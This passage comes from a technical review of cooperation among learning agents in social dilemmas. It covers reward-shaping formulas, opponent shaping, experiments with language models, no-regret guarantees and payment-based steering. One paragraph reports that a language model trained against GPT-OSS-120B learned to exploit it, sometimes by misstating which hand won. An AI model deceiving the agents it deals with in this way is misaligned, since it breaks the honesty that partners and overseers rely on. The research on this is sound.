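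With w = 0.5, both agents are rewarded for exactly what is best for the pair. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a two-agent version of Cleanup where the cleaning tool failed half the time. In all ten runs, one agent did the cleaning and the other only ate. The pair earned 0.18 per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish agents and 0.31 for the best method in the study. Hughes and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, its partner's exploration mostly lowers the shared reward, so the partner learns to do little.

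The best method added a preference for equality:

$$u_i=\Big[(1-w)\,r_i^{\,\rho}+w\,r_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\Big]^{1/\rho}$$

At ρ = 1 this is the weighted average from before, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality. With w = 0.5, rewards of 4 and 4 give 4 at any ρ, while rewards of 8 and 0 give 4 at ρ = 1 but only 2 at ρ = 0.5. Since agents rarely earn rewards at the same time, Wei and colleagues apply the formula to each agent's discounted future rewards.

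With w = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs. In separate tests, stronger altruism made the agents clean more, while a stronger preference for fairness spread the work more evenly without increasing it. In Harvest, two such agents earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 when they shared the average reward, but this comparison comes from a single random seed. With five agents in Harvest, results still deteriorated during training at every fairness level tested.

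### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues borrowed a different formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With N agents, each one's reward becomes

$$u_i=r_i-\frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The first penalty applies when others earn more than the agent, and the second when they earn less, so a measures something like envy and b something like guilt. Economists call the combination inequity aversion. To compare agents that earn rewards at different times, Hughes and colleagues replaced the rewards in the penalties with running totals in which older rewards count for less.

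Guilt helps agents learn because the penalty comes as soon as an agent gets ahead of the others. Overharvesting does lasting damage, but the damage shows up in the agent's own rewards much later, when it is hard to connect with its cause. Envy works indirectly, by giving agents a reason to fine those who are getting ahead.

In Cleanup, guilt worked best, but only if enough of the five agents had it. Envy did not increase cooperation in that game. In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt, and even one envious agent out of five improved the outcome.

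The strongest results came from an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of only 0.05. In the prisoner's dilemma, this guilt weight lowers a lone defector's reward from 5 to 4.75, which is still more than the agent would get by cooperating. These weights therefore depend on the agents being able to punish each other.

### Rewards for influence

Natasha Jaques and her co-authors tried rewarding agents for influencing one another. Their bonus for agent *i* is

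$$c_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{KL}\Big(P(a_j\mid a_i)\ \Big\|\ \sum_b\pi_i(b)\,P(a_j\mid b)\Big)$$

P(a_j | a_i) is the probability of agent *j*'s next action given what agent *i* just did. The second distribution averages over everything agent *i* might have done instead, much as the aristocrat utility does. If agent *j* would have behaved the same way whatever agent *i* did, the bonus is 0.

The bonus doesn't depend on whether the influence was good or bad. Suppose agent *i* has two equally likely actions, one that makes its partner cooperate with probability 0.9 and one that makes it cooperate with probability 0.1. Both earn a bonus of about 0.37. Wei and colleagues note that influence rewards improved coordination and led to meaningful communication, but the environment's own rewards still have to determine what the agents coordinate on.

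### Exchanging rewards

Agents can also pass rewards to each other directly. *Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards**, present a method called DRIVE in which the payments adjust to the size of the rewards. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected announces its reward, rᵢ. Each neighbour *j* replies with its own recent average minus that figure:

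$$\Delta_{ij}=\bar r_j-r_i$$

The agent adds the lowest reply it receives and subtracts the lowest reply it sends:

$$u_i=r_i+\min_j\Delta_{ij}-\min_j\Delta_{ji}$$

If it receives or sends no replies, the corresponding term is 0.

Suppose an agent keeps defecting against a cooperator whose average has fallen to 0. The defector announces 5 and receives a reply of 0 − 5 = −5. It ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5, so they have swapped rewards. Altmann and colleagues prove that this swap makes cooperating the better action whatever the other agent does.

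The proof assumes that the cooperator's average has already fallen that far. If the pair has been cooperating and the average is still 3, the reply to a first defection is −2, and the defector keeps 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. The defector is therefore penalized only as it continues to exploit the cooperator.

### Selfish newcomers and changes of scale

Applying each formula to the same prisoner's dilemma shows how such an agent would treat a partner that doesn't share its preferences:

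| Agent's reward | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own only | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Altruism, w = 0.7 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Altruism and fairness, w = 0.7, ρ = 0.2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Inequity aversion, envy 5, guilt 0.05 | 3 | 4.75 | −25 | 1 |
| Inequity aversion, envy 5, guilt 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −25 | 1 |
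| DRIVE, after repeated exploitation | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

A selfish newcomer can exploit the altruist indefinitely, because the altruist values the payoff of 5 that the newcomer earns. Adding fairness makes the agent defect in return, but only by a narrow margin. At ρ = 0.6, the value Wei and colleagues chose for Harvest, the agent would value cooperating with a defector at 2.8 and would keep cooperating. They also found that their agents tended not to punish free riders.

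Inequity-averse agents defect against defectors. With a guilt weight above 0.4, they also prefer to cooperate with cooperators, which turns the game into something like a stag hunt, where mutual defection remains an equilibrium. At a weight of 0.05, they defect against everyone. This is consistent with experiments by Altmann and colleagues, in which agents with the weights from Hughes's study failed to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

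DRIVE makes cooperation the better choice in both cases, but only if defectors announce their rewards. A newcomer that stays silent keeps its 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence brings no stable advantage because the silent agent gives up the benefits of the exchange, but their own analysis of a two-agent game shows that it keeps the full reward for defecting. False replies could also lead to unjustified penalties.

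If every reward is multiplied by 10, so are all the values in the table, and the agents' preferences stay the same. Incentives of a fixed size are more sensitive to scale. In MATE, an earlier exchange method, agents pass each other tokens worth a fixed amount. Tokens worth 1 are just enough to make cooperation worthwhile in this prisoner's dilemma, but after the change they would have to be worth 10. An influence bonus would also lose nine-tenths of its relative weight.

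Altmann and colleagues changed the rewards during training in several games, in one case raising them gradually to five times their original size. Three of the four patterns of change had little effect on DRIVE, and the fourth, in which rewards sometimes almost vanished, caused brief dips in cooperation. Cooperation under MATE and LIO often fell considerably. The changes also affected inequity-averse agents in two of the games, even though, judging by the formula, their preferences shouldn't change.

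All these comparisons require the agents' rewards to be in the same units. If only one agent's rewards were multiplied by 10, DRIVE and inequity aversion would treat it as an exploiter even when it cooperated.

DRIVE has no weights to set, which is an advantage over the other formulas. Hughes et al. and Wei et al. found their weights by trying many values and keeping those that gave the best results. The best fairness setting differed between Cleanup and Harvest, so a designer would probably have to repeat the search for each new environment.

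### Learning the reward from group results

A designer may find it easier to say which of two outcomes is better for the group than to choose weights. Caftory and colleagues score complete episodes of Harvest by a social measure, such as the total number of apples eaten. A neural network then learns a reward R for each observation and action, so that the better of two episodes, x, tends to have a higher total than the other, y:

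$$P(x\text{ is better than }y)=\frac{e^{\sum_x R}}{e^{\sum_x R}+e^{\sum_y R}}$$

This applies the Boltzmann formula to episodes, with T = 1. Each agent then trains with PPO on the learned reward instead of the apples it eats.

Selfish PPO agents never escaped the collapse in Harvest, but agents with the learned reward did. In one version of the method, the network learned to value an apple less when there were no others around it. This discourages agents from eating the last apple in an area, and nobody programmed it. The designer can pursue another goal just by changing the measure and retraining. In another version, equality fell steadily when the measure was the total alone, but stayed high when it was the total multiplied by equality.

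In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) sought a reward that would help groups of agents withstand shocks. They recorded 500 episodes in which two agents moved at random and some apples disappeared halfway through. They ranked the episodes by how well consumption, the apple supply, equality and access to food held up compared with an undisturbed episode. They then learned a reward from this ranking and added it to each agent's reward for eating.

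In tests with new kinds of shock, the two agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, much less often than agents trained with ordinary rewards, and they also ate more in total. In a larger world, four agents ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for selfish PPO learners. The four agents' average resilience score was also higher, but the difference was not significant.

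The designer still makes important choices when the reward is learned. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared 27 versions of the learned reward, and some with high resilience scores produced agents that hardly ate. The version they chose relied on six hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest apple, and on a full view of the world.

Multiplying all the apple rewards by the same number wouldn't change how Caftory's method ranks episodes by their totals. In the other method, the same change would alter the balance between the learned reward and the reward for eating. Neither learned reward would restrain a selfish newcomer, because each affects only the agents that train on it.

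### Agents that account for others' learning

The alternative is to change the learning rule and keep the rewards the same. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and his co-authors did this with an algorithm called LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness").

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. An ordinary policy-gradient learner treats θ₂ as fixed. LOLA assumes that the other agent is about to take a learning step Δθ₂, and adds a term for it:

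$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\alpha\left[\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_1}+\left(\frac{\partial\,\Delta\theta_2}{\partial\theta_1}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_2}\right],\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial\theta_2}$$

Here α and η are the two agents' step sizes. The extra term has the same structure as LIO's gradient, with agent 1's behaviour in place of the rewards it gives agent 2. It estimates how much agent 1 would gain or lose by changing what agent 2 learns next.

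This term favours cooperation only if the agents have some memory. Without memory, if agent 1 cooperates with probability p, agent 2 gains 1 + p by defecting. Cooperating more would make agent 2 learn to defect faster, so the extra term pushes agent 1 towards defection.

An agent that remembers its partner's last move can make cooperation more rewarding for that partner. Suppose agent 1 always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates with probability q after its partner cooperates. A partner that always cooperates earns 3q per round, while one that always defects earns 1. Agent 1 can therefore teach its partner to cooperate by raising q, which benefits agent 1. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

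The same reasoning can lead to extortion. At q = 0.6, the partner still does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.8 per round. Agent 1 earns 3.8, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Learning-aware agents may therefore cooperate or exploit, depending on whether their partners can resist.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, point out that LOLA assumes knowledge of the other agent's learning rule, depends on noisy estimates of second derivatives and looks only one update ahead. The computation it requires also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

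Advantage alignment avoids the second derivatives by assuming that the other agent chooses its actions by the Boltzmann formula. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage for the agent, A¹. Advantage alignment replaces A¹ at time t with

$$A^1_t+\frac{\gamma}{T}\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

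where A² is the advantage for the other agent, and T is the temperature the method assumes for the other agent, which in practice the designer tunes. The sum shows how well agent 1 has been doing recently. If it has been doing well, the extra term reinforces actions that help the other agent. If it has been doing badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt the other agent.

For example, suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +3 for its partner, with T = 2 and a discount factor close to 1. If agent 1's recent advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + ½ × 3 × 2 = 2, and the agent learns to cooperate more. If they add up to −2, the total is −4, and it learns to cooperate less. An ordinary learner would use −1 in both cases.

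### Language models in social dilemmas

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models are less likely to fall into mutual defection because they have already learned something about human norms. It trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three dilemmas. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, disguised by calling the actions A and B, the models at first cooperated more than selfish play would predict. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made them greedy in every game.

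One of the games, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. In each round, both players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. Ten coins are at stake, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests.

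If the player with the losing hand always gives way, the winner earns 100, so each player averages 50 over many rounds. If both always ask for all the coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Models trained on their own rewards ended up averaging 27.5, because they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues compared a change of reward, in which each model earned the sum of both players' rewards, with a change of rule, in which models used advantage alignment. They tested the trained models with partners of the same kind and with greedy ones:

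| Training | Average reward with a similar partner | With a greedy partner | The greedy partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary, summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment, own reward | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Players trained on summed rewards did almost perfectly together, but when only one player had summed rewards, that cooperator did badly. Models trained with advantage alignment did somewhat less well together, but a greedy partner gained little from them. These models answered greedy proposals with greedy ones and returned to cooperating when their partner did.

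The mixed pairs rank differently on social welfare alone. The exploited cooperator and its greedy partner earned a combined 68.1, while the advantage-alignment player and its greedy partner earned a combined 56.2. But that comparison treats the greedy player as fixed. When Piche and colleagues trained a new model on its own reward against a fixed advantage-alignment model, the new model learned to cooperate because that was its best response.

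A new model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, learned to exploit it instead, sometimes by misstating which hand beat the other. GPT-OSS-120B was running with low reasoning effort, so the result may not apply to current models.

Advantage alignment wasn't fully reliable, as two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and the model's output became malformed. But the extra term was responsible for the cooperation, since removing it lowered average reward in the prisoner's dilemma from 2.96 to 1.0, the reward for mutual defection.

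Learning-aware agents can also exploit their partners. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of small language models with PPO. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each. The researchers then replaced one learner with a "shaper", which updated its policy only after five games, while its partner updated after every game. The shaper therefore learned how its behaviour affected its partner's learning, much like the mechanism in *The Good Shepherd*. It ended up earning 3.96 per round, while its partner earned 0.10.

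Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation scored higher than any other outcome. The pair cooperated in every run, and the ordinary learner earned 2.86. When the shaper instead received the sum of both rewards, it learned to cooperate while its partner defected. The same learning rule thus led to exploitation, cooperation or self-sacrifice, depending on the reward.

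### What each approach needs

Changing the rewards works best when one designer controls all the agents. During training, the altruistic and inequity-averse agents need to know what the others earn, and Hughes's inequity-averse agents also see the others' recent rewards as they play. DRIVE needs partners that follow its protocol and report honestly.

Advantage alignment needs the other agent's advantages only during training, when the designer has them because the model plays against current and earlier copies of itself. After training, the model needs only the information an ordinary player would have. In a bargaining game without messages, leaving out the earlier copies lowered average reward from 111 to 83, about what greedy players earn.

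Variety among training partners may remove the need for a special learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks with access to the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen responses to the previous round. The agents received no label identifying which kind of partner they had. Agents trained with an ordinary actor–critic algorithm on their own rewards learned to cooperate with each other, as did agents trained with a new method based on prediction.

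The agents learned to defect when they trained only against each other, and also when they were told who their partner was. Weis and colleagues explain this by distinguishing learning within a game from learning across many games. An agent that faces unknown partners learns to work out, during a game, how its partner behaves and to adapt to it. This leaves it open to extortion, and other agents slowly learn to extort it over many games. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

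They tested the steps of this explanation separately. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to adapt within a game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation.

This approach requires no access to a partner's rewards or learning rule, but the designer has to choose a suitable range of training partners. That was easy in the prisoner's dilemma, where five probabilities describe every simple opponent. The right choice is much less clear in Harvest or in a negotiation between language models.

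## How much a designer must know about the learners

A designer often has to choose rewards without knowing how the agents learn. Rival firms keep their pricing software secret, and users can replace the programs that act for them. Some guarantees assume only that each agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average reward ends up at least as high as that of the best single action in hindsight.

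Many simple rules achieve this. The most common, multiplicative weights, adds up what each action would have earned in every past round and applies the Boltzmann formula to the totals. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, a temperature of about 120 keeps the average regret below 0.01 per round, whatever the other agents do.

### Where no-regret play leads

After K rounds, an agent's average regret about not always having taken action b is

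$$\frac1K\sum_{t=1}^{K}\Big[r_i(b,a_{-i}^t)-r_i(a^t)\Big]$$

where aᵗ is the combination of actions in round t. Suppose this approaches zero or less for every agent and every b. The frequencies of the different combinations then approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions from which no agent would gain, on average, by committing in advance to a single action. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents choose independently. Only the long-run frequencies have to approach this set, so the agents' behaviour may never settle.

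Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives an example that amounts to four drivers choosing among six roads, where the travel time on a road equals the number of drivers on it. The drivers could take separate roads, for a total travel time of 4. Instead, they use only roads 1, 3 and 5 on half the days and only roads 2, 4 and 6 on the others. Each day, two of them share a road and the other two drive alone, with every such arrangement equally likely. The total is then 6, or 1.5 per driver. A driver who always took road 1 would also average 1.5, because the road would have no other drivers on half the days and an average of one on the rest. The same is true of every other road, so no driver has any regret, although three roads are empty every day.

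If the agents in a prisoner's dilemma are no-regret learners, the designer can predict mutual defection in nearly every round without knowing which learning rule they use, because cooperating always lowers an agent's own reward.

But the assumption excludes many of the learners discussed so far. Boltzmann Q-learners at T = 1 keep a regret of 0.28 per round in this game. Two agents that cooperate by playing win-stay-lose-shift have a regret of 2 per round, because the calculation treats the other agent's actions as fixed and so ignores the punishment a defection would have brought. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, point out that an agent that takes such reactions into account can easily have high regret in the usual sense. They avoid the problem by having the designer commit to a mechanism that doesn't respond to the agent's past behaviour.

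### A guarantee for smooth games

Roughgarden identified a class of games in which every no-regret rule leads to a reasonably good outcome. Let Cᵢ be agent i's cost and C the total cost. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two combinations of actions a and a\*,

$$\sum_i C_i(a^*_i,a_{-i})\le\lambda\,C(a^*)+\mu\,C(a)$$

The left-hand side adds up the cost each agent would incur if it alone switched from its action in a to its action in a\*. The condition therefore limits how much the others' actions can hurt an agent that switches.

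Now let a\* be the combination with the lowest total cost, and let C̄ be the average total cost over many rounds of learning. If R̄ᵢ is an upper limit on agent i's average regret, then

$$\bar C\ \le\ \sum_i\frac1K\sum_t C_i(a^*_i,a^t_{-i})+\sum_i\bar R_i\ \le\ \lambda\,C(a^*)+\mu\,\bar C+\sum_i\bar R_i$$

The first step uses the agents' low regret about not always having taken their actions in a\*. The second applies the smoothness condition in every round. If μ is below 1, rearranging gives

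$$\bar C\ \le\ \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(a^*)+\frac{1}{1-\mu}\sum_i\bar R_i$$

The second term disappears as regret vanishes, leaving an upper limit on the price of anarchy, which for costs is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. The same limit applies to Nash equilibria, coarse correlated equilibria and learners that never settle.

If travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. For example, suppose a road's travel time equals its number of drivers, and that y drivers would use it in the best plan and z actually do. The drivers' total travel time on the road is then y² in the best plan and z² in practice. Anyone who switched to the road alone would find at most z + 1 drivers there, including themselves. The sum of these travel times over the y drivers is therefore at most y(z + 1), which is never more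 than (5/3)y² + (1/3)z² when y and z are whole numbers.

The limit is therefore (5/3)/(2/3) = 2.5 times the best total. The four drivers' best total is 4, so their average total under any no-regret rules is at most 10. The arrangement with a total of 6 is well within this limit. If each driver still had an average regret of 0.1, the limit would be 10.6.

A similar result holds for some difference rewards. Suppose the group's utility, G, is never negative, never falls when an agent contributes more, and rises by less for a given contribution when the others have already contributed more. An example is the total value of the tokens that a team of rovers collects, if each token counts only once. If each agent's reward is G minus what G would be without that agent, the game is what Roughgarden calls a valid utility game, and any no-regret learners achieve at least half the best possible G on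 average. The crowded bar doesn't qualify, because an extra guest can lower G.

### When the learning rule still matters

These guarantees have to cover the worst coarse correlated equilibrium, so they are not very informative about games whose equilibria differ widely in quality. In the stag hunt, no-regret learners may both hunt stag, for a welfare of 8, or both hunt hare, for a welfare of 4. They could also alternate together between the two, which would earn each learner 3 on average, whereas a learner that always hunted hare while the other alternated would earn 2.5. No guarantee that covers all no-regret rules can exceed a welfare of 4.

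A specific learning rule can do much better than no regret alone guarantees. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) proved in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* that, in almost all games where users choose among shared resources, multiplicative weights with small learning rates converges to pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. This rules out some very bad outcomes that no regret allows, such as the correlated equilibria in one load-balancing game that are exponentially worse than any Nash equilibrium.

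If the roads differed very slightly, the theorem would apply, and multiplicative weights would lead the four drivers to take separate roads. Their total travel time would be about 4, while the general guarantee would still be only that it is at most about 10.

Small changes to the learning rule can also affect whether agents converge. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, compared two versions of the rule with a constant step size ε. Before rescaling, the first multiplies the probability of an action with cost C by 1 − εC, and the second multiplies it by (1 − ε)^C. With ε = 0.1 and C = 2, the factors are 0.80 and 0.81. The first version converges to Nash equilibrium in congestion games, but the second can cycle or become chaotic even with two agents and two actions.

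### Steering with payments

A designer who doesn't know the learning rule can still change the rewards so that only one outcome is compatible with no regret. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) studies a mediator that tries to move agents to a chosen equilibrium. The mediator knows the game and an upper limit on the agents' regret, observes their actions, and can pay but not fine them.

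A mediator with a fixed total budget, however large, can't guarantee that it will steer no-regret agents away from a bad equilibrium. Suppose two agents favour that equilibrium. Whenever the mediator's offers would make leaving it worthwhile, they choose actions that collect a sizeable payment, and otherwise they return to it. The mediator runs out of money after a limited number of these payments. The agents' total regret also stays limited, so their average regret vanishes and they still satisfy the no-regret assumption.

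A total budget that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is enough. In the stag hunt, the mediator can pay an agent that hunts stag a small bonus α, plus 2 if the other agent hunts hare:

| Agent's action | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 + α | 0 + 2 + α |
| Hare | 3 | 2 |

Stag is now better by at least α whatever the other agent does. If an agent's average regret is at most ρ, it can therefore hunt hare in at most a share ρ/α of rounds. The compensation of 2 is due only when the other agent hunts hare, so the average payment to each agent is at most

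$$\alpha+\frac{2\rho}{\alpha}$$

A smaller bonus costs less per round but gives the agents less reason to change. The limit is lowest when α = √(2ρ). For instance, if total regret after K rounds is at most 2√K, then ρ = 2/√K, which gives these figures:

| Rounds | Bonus α | Largest share of rounds hunting hare | Largest average payment per agent | Largest total payment per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
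| 10,000 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.40 | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 3% | 0.13 | about 126,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.04 | 4 million |

The average payment vanishes because the large compensation is rarely due once both agents hunt stag. The mediator doesn't have to know whether the agents use multiplicative weights or another learning rule. But it must know the rewards well enough to set the compensation, and it must keep the offer in place.

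This works only because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. The mediator would have to pay each agent at least 2 in every round of mutual cooperation, so the average payment couldn't approach zero.

Agents are harder to steer in games with several steps if the mediator sees only the moves they actually make. Sometimes the mediator can avoid paying agents already at the good equilibrium only by offering the payment for switching in a situation that rarely arises. Because the situation is rare, the payment must be large to affect an agent's choice. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no constant limit on the payment per round is enough for all such games. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, steering is possible and the average payment still approaches zero.

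### When the learners' rewards are unknown

Steering is harder when the designer knows neither the learning rule nor the rewards. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, studied this problem for a player that can influence a learner only through its own actions. The player aims to earn at least its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing to a strategy and letting the other agent choose its best response. Earlier work showed that, under mild conditions, a player that knows the learner's rewards can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner.

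A player who doesn't know the learner's rewards can't always get its Stackelberg value. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar constructed two games that differ only in the learner's rewards. Whatever method the player uses, some no-regret learner keeps the player below its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the games. This is possible because a no-regret learner has some freedom in how it responds, which it can use to keep the player from working out its rewards.

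They also found that several kinds of additional knowledge are enough. One is a sufficiently accurate estimate of the learner's rewards, which lets the player choose a strategy slightly on the safe side of the point where the learner would switch actions.

Another is knowing that a learner with two actions always moves towards the better response to the player's last strategy. Suppose the player in the stag hunt hunts stag with probability 0.5 and sees the learner move towards hare. The player then tries 0.75 and sees the learner move towards stag, so the threshold lies between the two. After ten trials like these, the player knows the threshold, which is 2/3, to within 0.001.

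The third is knowing the learner's exact update rule and step sizes, for a family of rules called mirror ascent. Multiplicative weights belongs to this family. With step size η, each round changes the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities by

$$\Delta\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=\eta\,(r_1-r_2)$$

If η is 0.1 and the logarithm rises by 0.2, the first action must have been worth 2 more. When the updates are noisy, the player can average over many rounds.

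A designer can use payments to learn an agent's rewards without knowing its learning rule. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider a designer who lowers the payment for whichever action the agent has just taken and raises the payments for the others. Suppose an agent's two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.3 to it, and the designer starts by paying 1 for either. The agent favours the first, so the payment for that action falls. On average, the payments approach 0.75 and 1.25, which make both actions worth 1.55. From the 0.5 gap between the payments, the designer learns that the first action is worth 0.5 more to the agent than the second.

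A learner's choices depend on earlier payments as well as the current one, which complicates the approach of raising one payment until the agent switches. An agent that has already earned much more than any fixed action would have earned can choose badly for a long time and still have no regret.

With several agents, the designer uses signals to learn about one agent at a time while paying the others to take specified actions. The number of rounds needed grows with the number of combinations of actions, which is 1,024 for ten agents with two actions each. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. The method also assumes that agents have no regret for each signal separately, as they would if they ran a separate learning algorithm for each one. This assumption is stronger than ordinary no regret but weaker than the one in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*,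 where the designer learns the agents' costs by treating their responses as a Nash equilibrium.

In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) combined learning and steering in games with several steps. Their designer doesn't know the agents' rewards and sees only how each game turns out, but it can recommend actions as well as pay for them. They proved that the agents' behaviour approaches the best equilibrium for the designer and that average payments approach zero. But the bound on average payments shrinks very slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is inversely proportional to the eighth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. They also assume that agents learn separately in each context the designer creates.

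The positive results are consistent with the impossibility result because a designer who pays the agents can change their rewards directly, while a player who can only choose its own actions has much less control over what the learner experiences.

### Agents that fall short of no regret

Real agents may always have some regret. In a smooth game, the guarantee weakens gradually as regret grows. If drivers' costs are up to 10% higher than under the best fixed choice, Roughgarden's limit for linear travel times rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

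*Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to mechanism design. The designer considers every approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each agent could gain at most a chosen amount by switching to a fixed action, and picks the mechanism with the best worst-case outcome across these equilibria. If that amount is large enough, the equilibria cover the behaviour of agents whose goals differ somewhat from what the designer expected, agents that don't fully maximise their rewards, and agents that also consider future rewards.

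Finding the worst equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, but Zhao and colleagues proved that an approximation is feasible in smooth games. They used this approximation to train a tax policy for a simulated economy. The policy raised welfare by up to 15%, even with imperfectly rational taxpayers who were not included in its training.

If the allowance is too large, the designer learns nothing from the assumption. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can never gain more than 2 per round by switching to defection, so an allowance of 2 would include every possible outcome, and the designer would have to prepare for all of them. A designer who assumes the agents are Boltzmann Q-learners can rely on much more precise predictions, but the mechanism may fail if the agents learn differently.

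Agents with private information can also be hard for a designer to predict. In an example from Camara and colleagues, a drug company designs trials for a regulator. Suppose the regulator secretly knows which drugs are good. It could use that knowledge after one kind of trial and ignore it after another, and still have no regret, so the company can't predict how the regulator would respond to a different trial. Camara and colleagues therefore assume that the agent uses its information fully and consistently, whichever mechanism the designer chooses. They call the corresponding measure counterfactual internal regret.

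### Misreporting to one's own agent

A designer who knows the learning rule may still be wrong about what the agents are trying to achieve. Users usually have to tell a learning agent their goals, for instance by entering the value of a sale into an advertising platform. Kolumbus and Nisan's *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) showed that users can gain by giving their own agents false information.

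In one of their games, the first user's true rewards are:

| First agent's action | Second agent chooses left | Second agent chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

The second user does better with right if the first agent chooses top, and with left if it chooses bottom. The first user always gets 1 more from bottom than from top. If both users are truthful, the first agent therefore learns to choose bottom, the second agent responds with left, and the first user gets 2.

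Now suppose the first user says that top and left is worth 5 instead of 1. The agents' average play then approaches a mixed equilibrium in which the first chooses top half the time and the second chooses left a quarter of the time. At that point, top and bottom look equally good to the first agent, since 5 × ¼ + 3 × ¾ = 2 × ¼ + 4 × ¾ = 3.5. The first user's true average reward is

$$\tfrac12\left(1\times\tfrac14+3\times\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(2\times\tfrac14+4\times\tfrac34\right)=3$$

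The false report makes the first agent choose an action that is worse for its user, but that choice changes what the second agent learns. The first user has in effect committed to a strategy, like the player seeking its Stackelberg value. As the first user's false value increases, its reward approaches 3.5. If the second user also misreports optimally, the users' rewards approach 3 and 4 as the first user's false value grows without limit, and both do better than if they had been truthful.

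In other games, misreporting harms the users. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose agents choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total production, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. The profits below use the true cost:

| Costs the firms report | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (the truth) | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.67 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.63 |
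| 2/5 and 2/5 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.60 |

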